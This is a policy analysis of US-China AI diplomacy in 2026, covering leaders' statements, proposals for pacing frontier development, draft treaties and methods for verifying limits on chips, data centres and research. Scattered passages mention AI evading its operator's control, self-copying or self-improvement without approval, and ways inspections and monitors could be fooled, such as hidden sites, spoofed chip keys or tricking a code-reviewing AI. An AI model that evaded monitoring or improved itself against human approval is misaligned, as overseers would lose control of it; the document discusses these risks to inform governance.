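Trump has rejected both global rules and a slowdown. Before the September summit he wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xi, however, said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control.

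CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after the summit Trump said the United States would not put on "brakes" and ruled out opening American technology to China. In Shenzhen he went further, saying the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI.

In the same Shenzhen remarks, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements". He added that "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." That position leaves room for talks, incident warnings and perhaps some American oversight of American companies, but not much for a joint limit on development or an international body with power over developers.

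Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, puts some pressure on developers directly. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said that American developers needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on military decisions. So the administration treats safety talks as separate from the race, which it still wants American companies to win.

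### What Beijing refuses

Chinese officials speak more favourably about restraint, but they have not offered to slow their own developers down. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said that China gives equal weight to development and security. He said countries should embrace new opportunities and fit the brakes before setting off, but he did not specify when they should slow down.

李, who directs a technology institute at a state-linked think tank in Beijing, quotes Wang's remark in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* and attributes the caution to a prisoner's dilemma, in which development speeds up even as calls to slow it grow louder. 李 argues that neither country will pause alone because each fears falling behind in computing, military AI and industrial standards. The article isn't official policy, but it suggests that some people close to the government see the problem much as American advocates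 of cooperation do.

The Foreign Ministry's clearest demand came on 28 September, when Guo said that China wanted the UN to have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system of AI governance. He also called talks with the United States an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

At the same briefing, a foreign reporter suggested that the new dialogue reflected American thinking because it covered only safety and warnings, whereas China had long favoured a broader approach that included ethical guidelines. Judging by 經濟通's report *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*, Guo restated China's support for the UN and did not dispute the comparison. An analysis from Tsinghua University in Beijing also says that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, leaving the United States to shape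 many of the proposed topics.

China also objects to groups that exclude it. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, another ministry spokeswoman, about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that governments should not divide it by ideology or form closed and exclusive circles (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China Daily made much the same complaint about Amodei's plan to start with democracies.

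Because Trump objects to global rules and China objects to exclusive groups, direct talks between the two governments are the most likely way to reach an agreement that affects developers. Testing is probably the most promising topic, because Bessent has already put it on the agenda and it doesn't require either country to stop developing AI. He has also said that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. But he has proposed only that the governments share good testing practices, so companies could still skip the tests unless their government made them compulsory.

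## What further agreements have been proposed?

Proposals from researchers, companies and their employees range from regular meetings of technical experts, which would not restrict developers, to a treaty banning the largest AI training runs, which would end the race to build more capable models. Amodei's proposal falls between these. He wants developers to slow down while the United States stays ahead, which gives China little reason to join.

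### Exchanges without bargaining

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would require the least of governments. Officials would compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, and experts outside government would discuss less sensitive subjects. If sharing technical details seemed too risky, officials would discuss general approaches to testing instead. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials will do more on safety only in return for looser export controls on chips.

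Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander make a similar case in their Brookings commentary. They would have experts start with AI that helps people attack computer systems or build weapons of mass destruction, and with errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They suggest the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons as a model for any joint statement. Neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's, so officials had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

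MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to stop releasing open-weight models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. The two countries could instead work on the shared problem that anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

Chris McGuire wants the talks to produce agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. Paul Triolo wants the governments to use the talks to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until the exchanges have restored some trust.

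Under these proposals, a developer might have to explain its testing methods to officials, but it wouldn't have to test more or delay any releases. The exchanges could relieve some of the pressure from governments if each government learned that the other takes the dangers seriously.

However, by refusing to bargain, the two governments would also give up the promise that could help developers most, which is that each will make its companies wait if the other does. Sheehan replies that safety work won't succeed if a country does it half-heartedly as a concession. That is convincing for work that takes skill and commitment, such as testing whether a model can evade its operator's control, but less so for a simple delay. If Chinese developers had to wait three months before each release, American developers would face less pressure even if nobody in Beijing cared about safety. Sheehan accepts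 that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

### Proposals from Chinese experts and joint meetings

Some Chinese experts want equally small steps. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's security centre proposes shared terminology, exchanges on safety testing, and exercises in which officials practise responding to AI failures, including malfunctions that look like attacks. Xiao also wants a way to communicate about incidents when it isn't clear who is responsible.

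Xiao would separate the management of shared risks from the competition over capabilities. This makes the proposed steps easier to accept, since neither country has to give anything up, but it also means they do not address commercial competition. Xiao responds to calls for broader agreements by saying that these may be unrealistic while trust is so low, and that familiarity between experts could slowly rebuild it.

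Chinese and Western scientists have asked for firmer limits at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao called for red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, participants added that developers should have to make a strong case for the safety of any model whose abilities exceed certain thresholds before deploying it.

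If both governments enforced these demands, developers in both countries would have to meet the same minimum safety standards, which would relieve some of the pressure from domestic and foreign rivals. But scientists can't bind governments, and the rule on self-improvement would still let developers race. For example, a company could use AI to design its next model and comply by having a manager approve each step. The statements are more useful as evidence that experts from both countries can agree on what to prohibit, which would give negotiators a place to start.

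### The employees' letter

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web counted 1,134 signatories. They asked for the ability to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They also wanted countries to coordinate in building them.

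Preparing the tools for a joint slowdown doesn't slow anyone. Developers would not have to slow down until someone decided to use the tools. If the rules then covered companies in both countries, a developer could slow down without falling behind any of its main rivals. The usual objection to a pause, that it would give China an advantage, applies only if American companies pause alone.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He argues that if companies and governments don't prepare, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. He also quotes OpenAI's response, in which the company accepted that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular trigger, so companies could agree to build the tools and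 then spend years disagreeing about when to use them.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei went further in September by asking developers to start slowing down. He doesn't want them to stop training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises the plan in his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

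1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

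Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The second would relieve pressure from domestic rivals, who are probably the largest source of competitive pressure. The third would deal with China and, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil"* (2026), would limit military uses of biology and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

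Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI follow human intentions. But he insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, he wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Democracies could therefore gain about a year at most by slowing down without falling behind China, and this would use up their whole lead. To gain two years, they would have to extend their lead or persuade China to slow down too.

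This helps explain why Amodei calls not only for restraint but also for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and for measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. If these measures worked, they would lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety.

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months by learning from American ones. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases protects the lead best but slows development least, because a company can keep building better models in the meantime.

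In November Amodei also asked Congress for a "speed limit" on AI that helps build its successors. After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models.

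The speed limit alone would take a long time to gain the year or two that Amodei wants. Even if every wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining one year would take four to six new models. In practice the gain would be smaller, since people could continue the research with older models during the wait. But the limit would matter more if AI began to produce new models every few weeks, the situation Amodei fears.

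Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that the plan depends on trusting the officials who could halt development. He also expects large companies to write rules that keep smaller competitors out. The waiting period would mostly restrict large companies, since they train the frontier models, but his doubts about the officials are harder to answer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz instead criticises Amodei on the grounds that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, pushes its rivals to race too. He says Anthropic could still set an example on safety even if it were in second place.

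The most serious problem is China's likely response. In a policy paper on how the AI contest might look by 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. Beijing would therefore be agreeing to slow down while it was behind and Washington was trying to keep it there. In an interview with CBS News, Amodei called the possibility that China won't slow down the "hardest dilemma". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

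### Plan A and its shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project proposes a better bargain for China in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI development together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The timetable below follows Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander also wrote parts of the scenario.

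| Period | What the governments do | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Agree to joint rules and move almost all AI chips into monitored data centres | Accept limits on training but keep selling existing models |
| Early 2030s | Raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate | Train and sell better models up to the ceiling |
| Mid-2030s | Hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts | Use AI at that level for safety research and other work |
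| Around 2040 | Allow superintelligence once they are confident it will be safe | Build it |

Each country would send auditors to the other's data centres. Alexander reports that the project expects the governments to find about 98.5% of existing chips. Developers would also have to publish their research, including improvements in AI training. The finished models would be available to people everywhere, so neither country could keep the best ones for itself.

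Plan A would relieve all three sources of competitive pressure. A company that spent longer on safety might reach the ceiling late, but its rivals couldn't move past it in the meantime. Governments would have less reason to hurry their companies, because both countries would have equally capable models. Publishing research would also reduce the pressure because, as in Gan's model, no company could get ahead by keeping its research to itself.

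The project argues that China would accept Plan A because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Roussel and colleagues' model seemed to show the opposite, that the country behind needs more convincing to pause. The conclusions differ because the pause in their model keeps the leader's advantage, while Plan A removes it.

In the earlier example, where the leader had a 95% chance of winning after a pause, the country behind kept to the pause only if *C*, the cost of a catastrophe, was above 3.9. Suppose the agreement instead guarantees each country half the prize, worth 0.5. The country behind would have only a 19% chance of winning if it raced alone, so it prefers the agreement at any value of *C*. The leader would have a 98.8% chance, so racing alone would be worth 0.988 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) to it. It therefore prefers the agreement only if *C* is above about 2.3.

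In this version, the United States becomes the country that needs convincing. This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a negotiator would have to choose between protecting America's lead, which gives China less reason to sign, and giving it away, which gives the United States less reason to sign. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a reply from Plan A's side concedes the related point that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up. The United States would then have more reason to sign.

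Plan A moves fairly quickly towards superintelligence because the project doesn't expect the agreement to last forever. One government might abandon it, or might have hidden chips that could give it a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let small groups train dangerous AI that monitors couldn't find.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the agreement would last even that long. He points out that inspections can't give either country a reason to stay in once leaders and the balance of power change. Both governments would also have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and whoever settled disputes. The project's partial answer is that the agreement has to last only until about 2040. But Americans will elect a president three times before then, and any winner could withdraw.

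The rule on publishing research has been even more controversial. In the discussion after the project's announcement, one commenter warned that someone would probably discover and publish a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make monitoring large data centres almost useless. The commenter wanted to make it a crime to share advanced research outside a small group with security clearance.

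The project's side replied that Plan A would also slow the search for more efficient methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also defends openness as a way to learn which developments are frightening and stop them. Another participant noted that secrecy poses a danger to a US-China agreement, because if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, either could use it secretly.

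The publication rule therefore relies on such a method being hard to find. It would substantially reduce competition between companies, but a single dangerous discovery could make the whole agreement unenforceable.

### A treaty against larger models

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades.

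The treaty would limit the number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from special exceptions |

Under the proposed agreement, developers couldn't even retrain DeepSeek's V3, a model released in late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. They could keep running and selling existing models, but could use no more than 10²³ calculations to train them further. OpenAI would need a Chinese inspector's approval for any medium-sized training run, and DeepSeek would need an American inspector's approval. The agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

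Companies would have 120 days to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so training a banned model on a smaller, unmonitored group would be impractical.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train, along with work on better AI chips. They admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, but cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. Without the research ban, 16 of today's chips could then train a model in a week that is as capable as one trained today at the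 treaty's upper limit.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. Even a surprise inspection would need both countries' consent, so either could block a search of its own data centres. Each would therefore rely heavily on its own intelligence services. If one found good evidence that another country was building superintelligence, it could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other members would agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. Neither power seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

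Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from its members, and members could use force against them too. Scher and colleagues think these measures are necessary because if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If China also paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

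The treaty would almost eliminate the pressure to develop more capable models quickly, because developing them would be illegal. But it would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose the benefits of better AI, America would give up its technological lead, and governments could abuse their power to monitor researchers. They argue that even a 10% risk of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could concentrate power far more than the treaty would. They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with less drastic steps to build confidence.

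Their main disagreement with Plan A is about whether AI can help make its successors safe. Plan A depends on this, because developers would build AI about as capable as the best human researchers, keep it in secure data centres, and use it to work out how to control more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated safety research an irresponsible gamble, because the first AI able to do the work may itself be unsafe or may not solve the problem quickly enough. If they are right, Plan A would stop too late, but otherwise their treaty would delay enormous benefits for decades with little need.

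### What could developers still compete over?

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Allowed up to a rising ceiling | Mostly banned |
| Selling existing models | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research on general-purpose AI | Companies must publish it | Banned if it increases capability or efficiency |
| Main areas of competition | Price, products and reaching each new ceiling first | Price, service and specialised products |
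| Countries outside the agreement | Offered access to AI and a share of the wealth | Denied chips, with sanctions or force if they pursue superintelligence |

Under Plan A, developers would still compete to build better models, but only within a limited range. The first to reach a new ceiling could win customers for a few months, so developers might still cut corners on testing. If the governments raised the ceiling often and in small steps, each company would have little time to profit from arriving first and would lose little by arriving late. Rare, large increases could each start a short race.

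The treaty would remove that contest, but the developer with the best model when the treaty began would keep its advantage, because rivals couldn't train a model to match it. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to rush through large training runs before then, and Chinese developers would be left with weaker models for as long as the treaty lasted. To avoid these problems, negotiators might have to stop new training as soon as talks began, or make the leading companies share their existing models.

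Developers would also keep competing on price under either agreement. This is much less dangerous than racing to build superintelligence, but it could still tempt them to spend less on preventing criminals from misusing the models they already sell.

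## Could each side check the other, and for how long would a pause hold?

The United States and China could probably check each other's large data centres fairly soon, if each let the other's inspectors in. They would have much more trouble finding small hidden sites or research that needs only a few chips. A pause in development would also get harder to maintain, because both countries would keep adding compute and a country that cheated late would need less time to catch up. In a worked example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries stop being willing to pay for enough checking after about 19 months.

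### Declaring and counting chips

Most verification plans start with AI chips, because they are expensive and few companies can make them. Each country would declare where its chips were. The other's inspectors would visit, count them, and install cameras to confirm none left the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use, though they take a lot of labour and can't cover a site continuously. A count would miss any chips a country hadn't declared, and it wouldn't show what the declared ones were being used for.

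New chips are easier to track, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would need access to Chinese factories too, especially as more Chinese developers switch to Huawei's chips.

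Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. The chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was close. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this as a new method that doesn't intrude on the owner, and suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. The weak point is the secret key each chip would use to identify itself, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

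### Finding hidden data centres

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's map of the largest data centres, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips.

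How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit if every chip matched an Nvidia H100 and performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

| Hidden chips | Power needed | What an observer might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
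|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | More than 300 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant beside a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A cooling plant and power supply on an industrial scale | 3 hours | 4 months |

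A country could break the stricter limit with a container of chips that nobody is likely to find. It would need a site with more than 30,000 chips to break the looser limit within a year, and a site that size is much harder to hide. But the looser limit allows training runs a thousand times larger than the stricter one does, and governments would have to lower it as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

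In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide those data centres. A steady 10 MW load can look like a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine in an electricity company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is trying to hide it.

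People may reveal sites that satellites miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers whistleblowers and ordinary spying the best ways to find secret projects, and both are available now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 by giving them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in their cases. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for a whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its inspectors interview staff at chemical plants.

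These methods work only if someone knows about the project and is willing to talk. A small site employs few people, and a government could choose staff it trusted or could intimidate. To act on a tip, inspectors would need the right to search an undeclared site at short notice. The chemical weapons treaty includes that right, but no country has ever used it.

### Telling training from everyday use

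Under most proposed pauses, companies could keep selling their existing models. Inspectors would then have to tell whether the chips in a declared data centre were serving customers or training a new model.

One approach is to account for the chips' time. The operator logs every job, inspectors rerun a sample to check the log, and the operator shows that too few hours remain for a prohibited training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If the limit is 10²⁴ calculations, a run of that size takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the total, so inspectors would have to verify more than 96% of the site's work. If the limit is 10²⁷, the site could not complete a run of that size within the month.

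The inspectors would need to repeat the jobs in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak their companies' code. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check the log against other evidence. Inspectors would record a timestamped code, called a hash, for all the data going into and out of the site. The hash wouldn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if someone altered the data. If the inspectors later questioned a job, the operator would have to show that it matched the recorded traffic. This is still a research proposal, and it would fail if the site had a hidden second connection.

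Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be enough to send text to customers but not to coordinate training across thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. However, one group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ calculations in about three months, so the method suits a higher limit better. It would also become less effective if researchers found ways to train models over slow connections.

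A more ambitious idea is to attach a guard processor to each chip. The processor would check what the chip was doing and destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished. Their fallback is to switch off any hardware that inspectors can't verify. That would prevent cheating, but developers would lose the income from serving customers on those chips.

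An agreement on safety tests needs a different kind of check, because a developer could submit one model for testing and sell another. Some Nvidia chips can already run approved code in a sealed area that neither side can read, and this could be used to show that the model sold is the one that was tested. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a government. Even a test of the right model could miss dangerous abilities, because researchers still can't reliably measure many of them.

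### Research that needs few chips

A country could use a pause to look for better training methods and leap ahead when the pause ended. According to an earlier study that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

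At companies that declare their work, AI could review all the code and alert inspectors only when it found forbidden research. This would protect trade secrets. However, someone might trick the AI, and inspectors would have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code. Inspectors could also work inside the company full time or require it to register research plans in advance, but none of these measures would reveal a secret laboratory.

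A secret laboratory may be limited in what it could achieve at small scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater would eventually want a big cluster. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run and rejected unfamiliar methods, the cheater couldn't use its discovery on declared chips. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough to monitor or interview. Scher warns that governments could abuse such powers to suppress opponents or legitimate research.

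These human limits will matter less as AI takes over more of the research. A hidden data centre could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, and inspectors would have nobody to interview. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. Research limits will probably be easier to verify before AI can do most of the work.

### When openness is itself a danger

Governments may refuse inspections even if the methods work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an inspected country has to be open enough for its rival to detect cheating, but not so open that the rival learns how to defeat it. Sometimes deterring cheating requires more openness than the country can safely allow, so no agreement is possible even though one would save both sides money.

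In their model, this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. If inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, because the country could allow more inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. They give Iraq as an example of what happens when inspections reveal more. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

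Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worse when the restricted weapon is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian equipment, because inspectors then need more access. The last problem is extreme for AI, since the same chips can run a chatbot, train a frontier model or analyse satellite images for an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit military competition but not valuable civilian uses.

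The conflict also gets worse when inspectors have to work close to other secrets. A purely commercial data centre contains company code and customers' data, but few military secrets. If a data centre also runs software for the air force, an inspector who checks the computing jobs might learn which targets the air force is studying. Even an inspector who only counts chips would learn how much compute the building has and where its power and cooling equipment is, which would help to plan an attack. The host government would want to keep inspectors out, and its rival would suspect a secret training run there.

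The governments could move military work to separate sites that are exempt from inspection. But an exempt site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ calculations in little more than a day. If the limit were 10²⁷, the site would need three years to reach it, so a small exemption might be tolerable. Alternatively, the governments could use equipment that reports only whether a site has complied. Both would have to believe that this equipment couldn't be fooled and wasn't being used to spy on them, and most of it doesn't exist yet.

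Inspections may be riskier for China than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be less dangerous for a country where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them. A country that conceals more has more to lose from an inspection. The difference would be smaller at American data centres that serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

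No verification system would catch every violation immediately, so each country also needs time to respond. In the preprint *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates catch-up time, the number of months a leader that paused would stay ahead of a rival that kept working. Gan is the only author, and most of the paper's inputs are assumptions.

In Gan's model, the country behind advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader's advances by copying or adapting them. The less there is left to copy, the slower it progresses. If research speeds stay constant, the catch-up time *T* is

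*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

Here *G* is the capability gap when the leader halts, *a* is how much the follower gains each month from its own research, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap the follower closes each month by copying.

Suppose the gap is 30 units, the follower's own research adds 1 unit a month, and copying closes 13.2% of the gap each month, or about 4 units at first. The follower is advancing by about 5 units a month, so it is six months behind at that pace. If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, according to the formula, because copying adds less each month as the gap closes.

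Gan chose the rate of copying to match the 12-month figure, which the AI Futures Project judged plausible. In the full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that copied nothing and still kept pace would need only six months to catch up. The calculation therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones, which nobody has measured well.

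Anything that slows the follower lengthens the catch-up time. Halving the rate of copying raises it from 12 to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3 months.

### If the leader slows down alone

A domestic rule looks much less effective once the model includes a foreign rival. The common rule in Gan's earlier paper reduced the chance of catastrophe to 6%, but a rival that started six months behind would overtake the companies obeying it after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until they finish, the companies have to use at least 0.85% of their compute for research into more capable AI, instead of 0.06%. The global chance of catastrophe is then 72%, because the rival's AI can cause one too.

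Some rules even raise the global risk. The table compares policies the leading country could adopt while the follower races. The first column of results applies if the danger ends everywhere when either country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner stops the other's programme. The second applies if both countries continue until they finish.

| Policy in the leading country | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both countries finish |
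|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 99% |
| A limit on the risk taken each month | 97% | 99% |
| A delay before research can use the newest model | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| A 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% | 94% |

The monthly limit cuts the risk from the leader's own development from 75% to 65%, and the delay cuts it to 68%. But both measures slow the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to catch up, so both countries are running very dangerous systems at once. Fixed shares of compute do better because they spread the slowdown over the whole period and put more compute into safety.

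This result depends on the assumption behind the first column. If both countries continue until they finish, the monthly limit and the delay have almost no effect, good or bad. The result is still a warning for plans such as Amodei's "speed limit", which would also make developers wait before using a new model in research. Such a rule is safer if the rival has to follow it too.

### Two conditions for a pause that both countries keep

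Two countries pausing together can pause for longer than the 12 months a leader can manage alone without losing its lead. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause lowers the global risk to 27%, hardly better than the leader's pause alone. At 24 months the risk is 7%, and at 36 months it is 2.3%. (If both countries continue until they finish, the 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79%.) Most of the benefit of an agreement therefore comes from a long pause, which is also the hardest kind to maintain.

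To find out whether such a pause would hold, Gan gives each country these payoffs:

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **The country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan assumes the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values behind them. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally unless one advances and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

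This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 each. Monitoring changes the choice because a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme. It would restart, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

Monitoring first has to deter cheating. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating has an expected value of 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p*. This equals 2.5, the value of cooperating, when *p* is about 32%. A country can therefore deter its rival even if it would miss two out of three violations.

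Monitoring has to catch a violation within the response window, while the other country can still respond before the violation becomes decisive. If monitoring would detect a violation an average of *m* times a month, the chance of at least one detection in a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *m* has to be at least 0.383/*w*, which is about 0.032 detections a month for a 12-month window.

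Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5, from cooperating, and monitoring also has to cost it less than that. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so *m* has to be below 1.5/27, or about 0.056 detections a month.

Both conditions hold only if 0.383/*w* is at most 0.056, so the window *w* must be at least 6.89 months. In a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause was worth.

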